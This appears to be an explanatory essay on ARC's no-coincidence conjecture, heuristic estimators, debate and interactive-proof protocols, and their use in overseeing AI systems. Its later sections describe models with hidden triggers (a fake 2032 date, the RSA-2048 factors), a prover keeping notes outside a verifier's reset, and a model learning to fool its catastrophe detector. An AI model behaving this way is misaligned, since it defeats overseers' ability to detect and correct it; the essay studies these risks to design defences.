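There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaves like a random rearrangement, each of them has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. So we should expect about 2ⁿ exceptions, and the chance of none is about

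(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, that means about a million exceptions among a trillion inputs, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10^455,000.

This probability is so small that we shouldn't expect even one zero-avoiding circuit to arise by chance. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers. Each layer randomly sorts the 3n wires into groups of three and applies one of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits to each group. For n = 20, the circuit has 8,000 gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 ways to choose and connect them. If each circuit had an independent 1 in 10^455,000 chance of being zero-avoiding, the expected number of zero-avoiding circuits would be below 1 in 10^385,000.

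But zero-avoiding circuits do exist. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. The calculation didn't account for this circuit because it treated every circuit as a random rearrangement, and this one has an obvious structure. According to the conjecture, every zero-avoiding circuit has some structure that can be described in a short certificate.

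The assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements is also unproved. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves a related result, that random reversible circuits with up to exponentially many gates can't be compressed by more than a polynomial factor. Such circuits therefore contain no large redundancy for a certificate to describe.

ARC tried simpler settings before choosing this one. The first was counting triangles in a random network whose points are split into three equal groups, with links only between different groups. With 10,000 points per group and a 1% chance of each link, we expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC's researchers proved that a very fast checker can accept short certificates for networks with far more triangles than expected, while almost never accepting any for random networks.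 Two other researchers, Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt, extended this result to longer loops and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle.

ARC next considered ordinary circuits with one output bit that always output 1. The conjecture would be uninteresting for these circuits, because W could run C on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always give the same output, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence for them. ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because an input that gives all zeros can be too rare to find, but these random circuits still don't behave like random functions. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits avoid both problems.

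The conjecture also depends on which gates the random circuits use. A reader of *A computational no-coincidence principle* on LessWrong pointed out that the Toffoli gate, a common reversible gate, turns 000 into 000. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore turns all zeros into all zeros, so it is never zero-avoiding. If random circuits contained no other gates, a W that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture.

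### Why 99% and not 100%

One bad input is enough to show that a circuit is not zero-avoiding, and a program can check that input quickly, but showing that a circuit is zero-avoiding requires ruling out all 2^(2n) candidate inputs. NP is the class of questions where every yes answer has a short certificate that a fast program can check, and coNP is the class where every no answer has one. "Is C zero-avoiding?" is in coNP because a bad input is a certificate for a no answer.

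Whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is also one of the hardest questions in coNP. Any circuit S with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z. The new circuit leaves x and y alone, keeps z if S(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if S(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, it stays that way exactly when S(x) = 1, so the new circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when S never outputs 1. (A footnote in ARC's post has this the wrong way round.) A checker that accepted some certificate for every zero-avoiding circuit, and none for any other circuit, could therefore also certify every circuit S that never outputs 1. That would imply NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

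The conjecture requires less, because W may accept certificates for circuits that aren't zero-avoiding, as long as few random circuits have such certificates. For example, the circuits built from S leave two thirds of their bits unchanged, which almost no random circuit does. W could accept a certificate showing this without determining whether S ever outputs 1.

This is easier because almost all random objects look random. For example, nearly every long random string of bits has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but not every string does. Similarly, W could first count the gates of each type in C and accept immediately if the proportions are very unusual, leaving only circuits that look more like random ones.

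In a comment on the LessWrong post, an ARC researcher wrote that 99% was a "lazy way" to avoid working out the exact fraction, and suspected that the conjecture also holds for all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits. The closer the required fraction is to 100%, the fewer circuits W can wrongly accept, and the more thorough its checks have to be.

### What an accepted certificate shows

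Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only the scrambled bits affect whether the circuit is zero-avoiding, and 2ⁿ of their settings end in n zeros. Each of these gives an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2^(−n), so the chance that none of them does is about 1/e, as in the SHA-256 example. About 37% of such circuits are therefore zero-avoiding by luck, and there may be no other explanation.

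W has to accept a certificate for each of the lucky circuits. The natural certificate is that the circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged, but this is equally true of the other 63%, so W will probably accept it for them too. An accepted certificate therefore shows only that C has some structure that could make it zero-avoiding, not that C is zero-avoiding. G should output a probability of about 37% for this circuit, whereas W can only accept and can't give a probability.

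Most of W's acceptances could even be wrong. If W accepted certificates for the full 1% of random circuits that the conjecture allows, almost none of those circuits would be zero-avoiding. The 99% guarantee covers only random circuits, so it gives no protection if an arguer chooses the circuit. They can look for one that has a suspicious structure but isn't zero-avoiding.

A rejection from W shows very little, just like a "?" from V. If W would reject every possible certificate, then C is definitely not zero-avoiding, but there are far too many certificates to try them all, even if they are only 1,000 bits long.

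The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find a certificate. For an obfuscated circuit, perhaps only the person who obfuscated it could write one. ARC adds that W might accept strings that can't naturally be read as descriptions of structure. ARC ultimately wants a checker that evaluates structural explanations, and the conjecture is its best attempt so far to make that precise.

### Attempts to settle the conjecture

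Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation, and both are likely to be very hard. If NP = coNP, there is an exact checker for zero-avoiding circuits, and it satisfies the conjecture as long as at most 1% of random circuits are zero-avoiding. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP are different, which is a famous open problem. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms probably can't prove it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit is zero-avoiding by pure chance. ARC still hopes to find a specific W that probably works.

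One reader suggested that no counterexample could be proved. A counterexample would be an infinite family of zero-avoiding circuits without short certificates, but a proof that every member is zero-avoiding could serve as the certificate. Neyman replied that this argument rules out only constructive refutations, because someone might still show that every possible W misses some zero-avoiding circuit without identifying that circuit.

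*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a March 2025 post by the computer scientist Glauber De Bona, shows how to strengthen the 99% under an extra assumption. Call C a false positive if it isn't zero-avoiding but W accepts a certificate for it. A fast algorithm can translate any circuit C into a circuit f(C) that is zero-avoiding exactly when C is not a false positive. De Bona's new checker requires certificates for both C and f(C). If C is zero-avoiding, so is f(C), and both certificates exist. If C is a false positive, f(C) isn't zero-avoiding, so W will often accept no certificate for f(C).

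The extra assumption is that this second test catches at least a fixed fraction of the false positives in every round. If it catches half, seven rounds reduce the error from 1% to below 0.01%. De Bona considers the assumption quite reasonable but hasn't proved it. The method doesn't reach an error of 0, because the certificates and the running time may grow very quickly with the number of rounds. An error of 0 would imply NP = coNP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, and the ARC researcher who explained the 99% said that many theoretical computer scientists think so too.

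*refuting NCP*, a set of informal working notes, tries several possible direct counterexamples without reaching a conclusion. One involves random logical formulas with so many clauses that they probably can't be satisfied. Being unsatisfiable is the expected outcome for these formulas, so it isn't a coincidence that needs a reason, even though proofs of it are usually exponentially long.

Another reader proposed a version for language models. Here the surprising property is that a transformer predicts text from some known random process well, and almost no random transformer should have a certificate. A checker could probably meet this version by testing the transformer on a sample of texts specified in the certificate. ARC dropped its first version for circuits because it had the same weakness.

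The broadest objection on LessWrong was that most mathematical truths have no reason beyond being true. The critic cited Gödel's result that some true statements have only absurdly long proofs, and Stephen Wolfram's view that the only way to learn what many simple programs do is to run them. For example, an arbitrary program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no shorter explanation than the run itself.

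Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, replied that facts like this are not surprising enough for the principle to apply. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 possible cases, so an event with a probability of 1% should happen in about 10 of them by chance. An event needs a reason only if it is so unlikely that it should not happen by chance in any of the possible cases. ARC chose the zero-avoiding property because its estimated probability is so small that no circuit of reasonable size should have it by chance.

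This answers the examples about arbitrary programs. It doesn't show that a structured circuit must have a short description of its structure, which is what the conjecture adds to Gowers's principle. The only direct evidence for that is Neyman's report that when ARC's researchers randomly picked small zero-avoiding circuits, the structure responsible was immediately obvious. They gave no numbers, and Neyman says the result doesn't settle the question for large circuits.

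The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained network's good performance would also be an outrageous coincidence for a random network. In 2025 ARC said its whole agenda rested partly on its belief in the conjecture, although it had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. If the conjecture turned out false, ARC might change direction. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher calls the general principle the agenda's cornerstone and finds it dubious even for mathematics, though at least somewhat plausible.

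In a 2026 reply to that post, an ARC researcher committed to a bolder claim. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as regularities without an explanation. It now expects to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For a chess network playing a known opponent, that would include deriving how much less likely the network is to win after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Answering a very specific question that takes n bits to state may require another n bits of advice. ARC still allows for unexplained regularities in data from the outside world, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in text, but it can no longer use this exception to excuse a failure to explain chess.

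## A heuristic estimator as judge between opposing arguers

Even if every striking fact has a short explanation, a judge sees only the arguments that people choose to submit. If an arguer withholds proofs from a proof checker V, the worst outcome is that V returns "?" for the claims they would have proved. But a heuristic estimator G always returns a number, so an arguer can lead it to a bad estimate without submitting anything false.

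### Nine true proofs against eleven

The sum of twenty digits that Christiano and colleagues use as an example shows how large the effect can be. G's default estimate is 90 and the true sum is 78. Nine of the digits are above 4.5, and they add up to 60. The other eleven add up to 18. Christiano and colleagues don't use the example to study opposing arguers, but the arithmetic is simple:

| Proofs submitted | Calculation | Estimate |
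|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| the nine digits above 4.5 | 60 + 11 × 4.5 | 109.5 |
| the other eleven digits | 18 + 9 × 4.5 | 58.5 |
| all twenty | 60 + 18 | 78 |

All nine proofs are valid. From them, V would certify only that the sum is between 60 and 159, which is true. G's estimate is wrong because G presumes that the eleven missing digits average 4.5. They average about 1.6, because the arguer left out the small digits.

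A judge who knew how the arguer had chosen the proofs could do much better. If the arguer submits every digit above 4.5, each missing digit is between 0 and 4 and averages about 2, so the estimate should be 60 + 22 = 82. The same reasoning gives 18 + 63 = 81 for the arguer who submits the low digits. But an arguer who expected the judge to reason this way could also submit the 3s and 4s, which would raise the estimate from 82 to 88.

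In an appendix on cherry-picking, Christiano and colleagues conclude that a robust estimate from untrusted arguments requires beliefs about how the arguments were selected. If an arguer picked the argument that raises the estimate most, the judge should take into account that the arguer found nothing stronger. The heuristic estimator G can't do this because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments come from.

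The obvious remedy is to let someone argue for the other side. With no limit on length, two opposed arguers reach 78 between them, but only by submitting all twenty proofs. The judge then has the complete calculation, which heuristic arguments were supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose instead that the two take turns, with one proof per turn, and each always submits the digit that helps most:

| Proofs from each side | Estimate |
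|---|---|
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 |
| 5 | 86 |
| 9 | 79 |

After four true proofs, the estimate equals its starting value. Ten proofs chosen at random would give 84 on average, slightly better than the 86 that ten proofs from the debate give.

### Estimates that never settle

The digit sum has only twenty terms, so the arguers eventually run out of things to say. Christiano and colleagues also give examples in which they never do. These use an infinite sum,

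X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …,

where s is between 1/2 and 1, each f(x) is 1 or −1 with no visible pattern, and G learns a value of f only from an argument that computes it.

If s = 2/3 and the signs behave like fair coin flips, the sum converges and has a variance of about 3.6, so X is probably within 4 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Roughly 150,000 of the first 300,000 terms are positive, and submitting only those would push G's estimate to about 100. By submitting more positive terms, an arguer could push the estimate as high as they liked, and an opponent could then submit negative terms to push it as low as they liked.

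Finite sums have a milder version of the problem. Suppose a million terms are each 0.001 or −0.001, with random signs. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1, but proving the values of all the positive terms would push the estimate to about 500. This error disappears only when the arguers have computed a large share of the terms.

Taking turns doesn't solve this. Even when both arguers play as well as they can, the estimate can favour the one whose proofs reveal values of larger magnitude. Suppose now that each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages 0, and that all proofs have the same length. Each proof from the arguer who wants a high estimate reveals a 2, while each proof from the opponent reveals a −1. The opponent's terms come earlier in the sum, where they have more weight, but this doesn't fully compensate. Although X is finite, the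 estimate grows without limit as the debate continues. With s = 2/3, it is about 60 after a million turns each.

A proven bound on X does not settle the estimate. Christiano and colleagues show this by cutting the original sum off at −1 and 1, so that X is provably between those limits. An arguer submits negative terms that total −100. The remaining terms would have to total more than 99 to bring the sum back above −1, which is extremely unlikely if their signs are random, so G should estimate X at almost exactly −1. The opponent replies with enough positive terms to bring the revealed total to 100, and the estimate jumps to almost exactly 1. The arguers can keep moving the estimate back and forth forever, whatever the true value of X.

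The replies get longer. By a rough calculation, the opening argument needs about 150,000 proofs, the first reply 1.2 million and the second 3.9 million. In practice the debate would end when one side no longer had the resources to answer.

### Rules of play

Whether the order of speaking matters depends on two values. One is the estimate that results when the side that wants a high number speaks last:

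inf_Π sup_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(Y | Π′).

This is the form that Christiano and colleagues use to define heuristic soundness. The other is the estimate when that side speaks first:

sup_Π inf_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(Y | Π′).

For the digit sum, the result is 78 in either speaking order, because the first speaker can submit all twenty proofs. For the infinite sum cut off at −1 and 1, speaking last gives 1 and speaking first gives −1, so the last speaker decides the result. Christiano and colleagues expect the same of some self-referential statements, where the "innermost quantifier wins".

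Soundness only requires that supporters of a true statement can keep its probability above 0 when they speak last. For a judge, it would be much better if supporters could speak first and know that no later argument could bring the probability back down to 0. The infinite sums show that this can't be guaranteed in general. Even if X is above 0, opponents can always submit enough negative terms to make that look almost impossible.

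A charge for length is another possible rule, and the limit that Christiano and colleagues proposed on the length of replies would serve as one. For a true statement φ and an argument π⁻ against it, the limit requires a reply π⁺ with

|π⁺| − log₂ G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where |π⁺| is the length of π⁺ in bits and δ is a constant. The logarithm measures how surprising φ still is after the reply.

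A small example shows why the limit includes the opponents' length |π⁻|. Suppose 500 of 1,000 terms are 1 and 500 are −1, so their sum is 0. Once opponents prove the value of every positive term, the sum can be 0 only if all 500 remaining terms are −1. G gives this a probability of 2^(−500), or 500 bits of surprise. Supporters could prove the value of each negative term, but that reply would also be at least 500 bits long. The statement is short, so without the allowance for |π⁻| it would break the rule even though it is true. The allowance covers the 500 bits because each of the 500 opposing proofs is at least one bit long.

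Christiano and colleagues don't think this term fully handles cherry-picking. It also does little to help a judge with limited time, who may have to decide before the reply arrives. In the digit sum, nine short proofs are enough to move the estimate by 19.5.

The 2022 acceptance test requires a good argument to keep the estimate about right whatever other arguments anyone submits, so cherry-picking threatens the test. Christiano and colleagues still consider the test realistic because cherry-picking seems to affect only badly behaved quantities, though they don't know how to define these. They write that if a subtler kind of cherry-picking worked on every quantity, it would "call into question the entire project".

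### Letting the judge ask the questions

An arguer can cherry-pick because they choose what the judge looks at. In an interactive proof, the judge makes that choice. The judge is a fast program called the verifier, which sends random questions to an untrusted prover. No matter how the prover behaves, the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability.

A standard protocol called sumcheck can show that the circuit (z₁ AND z₂) OR z₃ outputs 1 on exactly five of its eight inputs. The polynomial g = z₁z₂ + z₃ − z₁z₂z₃ equals the circuit's output when the inputs are bits, but it is also defined for other numbers.

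1. The prover adds up g over all settings of z₂ and z₃ and sends the result, z₁ + 2. The verifier tries z₁ = 0 and z₁ = 1 and checks that 2 + 3 = 5.
2. The verifier picks a random number for z₁, say 7, so the next total must be 7 + 2 = 9. The prover adds up g over z₃ alone and sends 7z₂ + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 8 = 9.
3. The verifier picks z₂ = 4, so the next total must be 29. The prover sends 28 − 27z₃, and the verifier checks that 28 + 1 = 29.
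4. The verifier picks z₃ = 2, which gives −26, and computes g(7, 4, 2) without the prover's help. It is 28 + 2 − 56 = −26, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had claimed that the count was six, it would have had to send a line other than z₁ + 2 in the first step. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so unless the verifier happened to pick that point, the prover would have had to defend another false total in the next step. The same applies at each later step until the verifier computes the last value itself. If the verifier picks its random numbers from a range of a billion, it accepts a false claim with probability at most about three in a billion.

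Similar protocols work for any circuit, so in principle a prover could convince a fast verifier of the exact number of inputs that make a neural network misbehave. But for a circuit with 256 input bits, the prover must sum over 2^255 inputs to compute its first message. Christiano and colleagues point out that interactive proofs often need such extraordinarily powerful provers, and they describe heuristic estimators as a kind of interactive proof that has very weak guarantees but that they hope will work with provers of realistic ability.

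Interactive proofs are also hard to apply to computations that rely on human judgement. In the last step of sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of g at numbers like 7. If the computation consults a person, that step has no formula, and nobody can ask the person a question in which one bit is 7. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) treat such a person as a black box. They note that the classical theorems about interactive proofs do not carry over to computations with arbitrary black boxes, and that some of these computations cannot be checked efficiently.

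*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore considers only robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers change. Guan and colleagues built a more efficient protocol for the same setting. The prover has to commit to a list of all the black box's answers. If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong, so the verifier can check a random sample. For ε = 0.1, thirty random checks would miss every error less than 5% of the time.

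The prover must not be able to change its list to suit the questions. In Guan and colleagues' protocol, the prover is an AI model that the verifier controls. The verifier restores the model to a saved state before each question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. This fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't restore. The prover does about as much work as the original computation. In a test with a simple image classifier as the black box, the verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, even when the full computation consulted it 67 million times. But the verifier saved time only on computations that consulted the classifier more than about seven million times.

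This removes the need for an extraordinarily powerful prover, but only where the original computation is feasible. The only known general way to settle exactly whether a network misbehaves on fewer than one in a million of 2^256 inputs is to count the inputs on which it misbehaves, and no prover can do that.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debate can also spare the judge from checking most of a long argument. In its recursive form, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge to decide.

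This can fail even when both debaters know that the claim is false. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and one debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test that shows x isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. To win, he must pick the range that contains a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments with debate as well as in theory.

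Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task. He no longer has to find the error but only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability for each answer.
2. Alice splits the question into a small number q of subclaims, and Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
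3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the last two steps for d rounds, until the question is small enough for a person to answer.

In each round, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong. The amount she gains or loses depends on how far Bob's earlier probability is from what his new probabilities imply or, in the last round, from the person's answer. The stakes rise each round.

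For the ten ranges, Bob can say that each of Alice's claims is true with probability 0.9 and that exactly one is false. Treating the claims as independent would give a 35% chance that all ten are true, so presuming independence would have misled him. If Alice picks a range without knowing where the factor is, Bob's probability is too low by 0.1 nine times in ten and too high by 0.9 the rest of the time. These errors average out to zero, so Alice can't profit by betting either way.

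Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. On nearly all questions, an honest Alice can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to errors in the subclaims. For any Alice, there is also a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided that training finds such a Bob.

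The guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Whichever answer is correct, there must be a proof of it that someone could check in a reasonable time with the help of human judgement.
- For an honest Alice to win, she must know the answer to every subclaim in her argument.
- The argument must be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρε.
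- The number q of subclaims must be small, because the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q). This is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten.

An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can be quite stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A long proof is much less stable because every step has to be right. If the debaters keep splitting a proof of T steps in half, ρ is 2 and there are log₂ T rounds, so the honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/(2T), or one in two million for a proof of a million steps. By the theorem's formula, the computation Bob needs to match such small stakes grows faster than T², so checking every step would take less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some delicate but correct arguments, though it does not need stability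 to protect against false ones.

The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue, so she can cherry-pick, but Bob has enough computation to defend himself. If she can compute the digits in the digit sum, he can too, and he would have no reason to keep estimating each one at 4.5. G lacks this defence because it computes only what the submitted arguments specify.

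A person still decides the final step, but the theorem treats that person as a black box, so it would also hold with a program in their place. For formal claims, a proof checker could decide the last steps, making the whole arrangement a computational judge. It would still cover only claims that have a proof of manageable length.

### Advice that the estimator has to trust

ARC's recent work has moved away from opposing arguers. Its matching sampling principle lets the explanation π include facts that G can't check, and places no requirement on how G behaves when π is misleading. ARC gives two reasons for this.

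The "train and explain" version already guarantees accurate estimates on average, so a developer who runs the explaining algorithm doesn't need to check its output.

Second, some useful facts have no short proof. In ARC's example, every θ gives a completely different random function, and someone picks the θ whose average output is furthest from 1/2. The chosen function has no structure that could explain its average, so π can only assert that the function is unusually unlucky.

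For example, suppose θ has 100 bits, which gives 2^100 functions, and each function assigns a random bit to each of about a million inputs. A typical function's average output is within about 0.0005 of 0.5. The most extreme function's average is about 11.5 standard deviations from 0.5, or roughly 0.5056 if it is above 0.5. If π includes how θ was chosen, G can estimate the function's average output without running it.

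Now suppose that G accepts only claims it can check. It can learn from π that the function behaves randomly, but not that someone selected it for its average. The best it can do is run the function on as many inputs as time allows and presume that half of the remaining inputs give 1. The typical errors are:

| Runs allowed | Sampling | G with the same number of runs | G with 100 times as many runs |
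|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0056 | 0.0051 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0051 | 0 |

With the same number of runs, G becomes less accurate than sampling somewhere below 10,000 runs. With 100 times as many, G stays more accurate, because by the time sampling is accurate enough to reveal the bias, G has checked most of the inputs. The factor of 100 is the number of bits in θ. ARC says that a version of the principle with verifiable advice would have to allow G this extra factor in running time. For a network with a billion parameters, that would mean at least a billion times as much computation, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to be able to run that much.

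A judge that trusted such advice would be easy to fool. An arguer could falsely claim that an ordinary θ was selected from 2^100 candidates, and G would move its estimate to 0.5056 with no way to check the claim. This is worse than cherry-picking, where every submitted argument is true.

ARC has also considered an approach in which G does check its advice. The advice π is a shorter program that is supposed to reconstruct θ, so G can run it and compare the result with θ. But the resulting estimate is reliable only if π can't be compressed any further. An arguer could submit a compression that passes the check but leaves out the structure that hurts their case, and nobody has a fast general way to detect this.

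### What the program checks

All of these proposals give a program something to check, but they differ in what it can check and what the judge has to take on trust:

| Proposal | Checked by a program | Presumed or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | every step of the proof | that the formal statement says what people meant |
| Heuristic estimator of 2022 | every deductive step | independence wherever nobody has pointed out a connection |
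| Interactive proof | the prover's answers to random questions | nothing about the prover's honesty, but it must be able to do the computation |
| Rewinding protocol | a random selection of the black box's answers | that the computation is robust and the prover has no outside memory |
| Prover-estimator debate | whether Bob's probabilities agree from round to round | the person who answers the final question |
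| Matching sampling principle | nothing in π | that π comes from an honest explaining algorithm |

Only the heuristic estimator of 2022 is meant to let a program weigh opposing arguments about claims that have no usable proof. Its weakness is that someone has to point out every connection that matters, so it suits debates in which both sides can find the relevant structure and have room to present it. If one side is much better at finding arguments or can produce longer ones, the estimate may reflect that advantage more than the truth, even though the program has checked every step.

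## From formal quantities to the oversight of AI systems

To oversee an AI system with a heuristic estimator G, someone has to turn a worry about the system into a quantity that G can estimate. ARC has focused on the probability that a system does something catastrophic. An older idea is to check whether the system produced a particular output for a different reason than usual.

### Training against an estimate

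In ARC's scheme for training with a catastrophe detector C, the quantity to estimate is E[C(M(x))], the probability that C flags the output of the AI model M on an input x from a distribution D. One training process adjusts D to raise this probability, while another adjusts M to lower it.

Ordinary adversarial training requires finding an input on which M misbehaves. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, propose estimating the probability of misbehaviour instead. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but it might spot a wrong detail, such as the president's name. If the testers randomize the name and other details, a few of the many combinations may be convincing, though the testers won't know which.

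Suppose three units inside M each check one detail, and M misbehaves when all three are active. An estimator that can detect this structure could estimate the probability of misbehaviour before anyone has produced a convincing fake, and training could then lower that probability.

Structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In ARC's example, three one-in-a-million conditions are independent, so the chance of all three occurring together can be estimated from about three million runs instead of about 10¹⁸. The estimate is very rough, because each condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million runs. With 100 million runs per condition, the typical error in each factor falls to about 10%. Direct sampling would still need about a hundred billion times as many runs for the same precision.

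This reduction depends on the three conditions being independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than if they were independent.

### Correlations and triggers outside the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked at the center from October 2023 to January 2025. In the third, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, the probability of such a prompt is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than other prompts. That would be a fact about the people who write them, and studying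 the model can reveal it only if the model has learned it.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only has to reflect the correlations M has learned. He finds this reasonable but doubts that such estimates would help with ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably contains no information about how often users will happen to trigger that misbehaviour.

A deliberate trigger can be even harder to deal with. Matolcsi uses Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any input distribution that testers could build today would produce those factors with probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the model's chance of misbehaving would be about that small, so training would have almost nothing to reduce.

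Hilton's talk suggests a partial answer, which is to describe a distribution without producing examples from it. His example is the set of all inputs that a hard-to-reverse function turns into a long string of zeros. "Inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is the same kind of description, but somebody would have to think of it in advance. Matolcsi writes that ARC acknowledged the problem and, as far as he knew, had no solution.

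### Rare outputs of small language models

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the task for any property of a language model's output that a program can compute. Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on a very simple property, whether the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was a particular one, such as "tree".

The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They found the true probabilities by running each model about a billion times.

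| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | rarely sees the target, so it amounts to guessing a constant | among the two worst |
| Gaussian fit | fits a normal distribution to values inside the model | among the two worst |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | splits those values in two and recombines the parts | in between |
| Importance sampling (two versions) | makes the target more common, then corrects for this | best |

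Quadratic logit decomposition comes closest to ARC's ideas, because it presumes independence. It runs the model on some inputs and splits the last hidden layer's values for each input into two parts, a and b. Then it pairs every a with every b. As a simplified example, suppose the target appears when a + b is above 10, and three runs give (6, 1), (2, 5) and (1, 3). None of these three sums is above 10, but one of the nine possible pairs has a sum of 6 + 5 = 11, so the estimate is 1/9. A thousand runs give a million pairs, but the program can count the successful ones without trying each pair if it sorts the values first.

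Importance sampling does not need to presume independence. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only after a word that appears in one input in a million. In 100,000 ordinary samples, the word will probably never appear. If the sampler makes the word a thousand times more common, about 100 samples should contain it. Counting each as a thousandth of a case gives 0.1 cases in 100,000, which is the correct probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton's versions used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to make more common. These gradients measure how small changes to the input affect the output.

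Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC's methods, which it was for these models. But it is weak evidence about structural explanations, because the decomposition used only the last hidden layer and ignored how the earlier layers produced its values. The decomposition would not even count as mechanistic by the rule of thumb in Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers. The rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, in the whole model or any part of it. Hilton also expects importance sampling to fail in the worst case, because gradients may not lead to a trigger that depends on a hard-to-reverse function.

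ARC then turned to simpler systems. Its later posts report estimation results for random networks, random products and very small trained networks, so the 2024 experiment is still its main test on language models.

### What has to be formal

G estimates the value of a formal expression, so M, C and D must be definite mathematical objects. M already is one, and so is C if it is a fixed program, even one that runs other AI models. ARC suggests building C from copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether M is doing anything suspicious.

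This makes "catastrophic" precise, but it undermines one reason for wanting a computational judge. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that learn what looks good to their evaluators. G contains no model of people, but C does, because its language models learned from people what counts as harmful. M could therefore learn which outputs C classifies as harmless. ARC says that if M were smarter than C, M could find ways to fool C. G might then correctly estimate that C almost never flags anything, and training against that estimate would reward harmful outputs that C misses as much as harmless ones.

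ARC treats defining the catastrophe as a separate problem, and Hilton says it would remain even if somebody solved the estimation problem. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the choice of what to reward the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. ARC would need a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, though it could be too slow to use in practice. The function would also have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

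D raises a different problem, because ARC's theorems assume inputs with a known formula, and nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that an estimator has to learn this from examples. It argues that learning from examples is safe for the inputs but not for M, because training has shaped M to look good to people and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the inputs that way unless somebody has tampered with the data.

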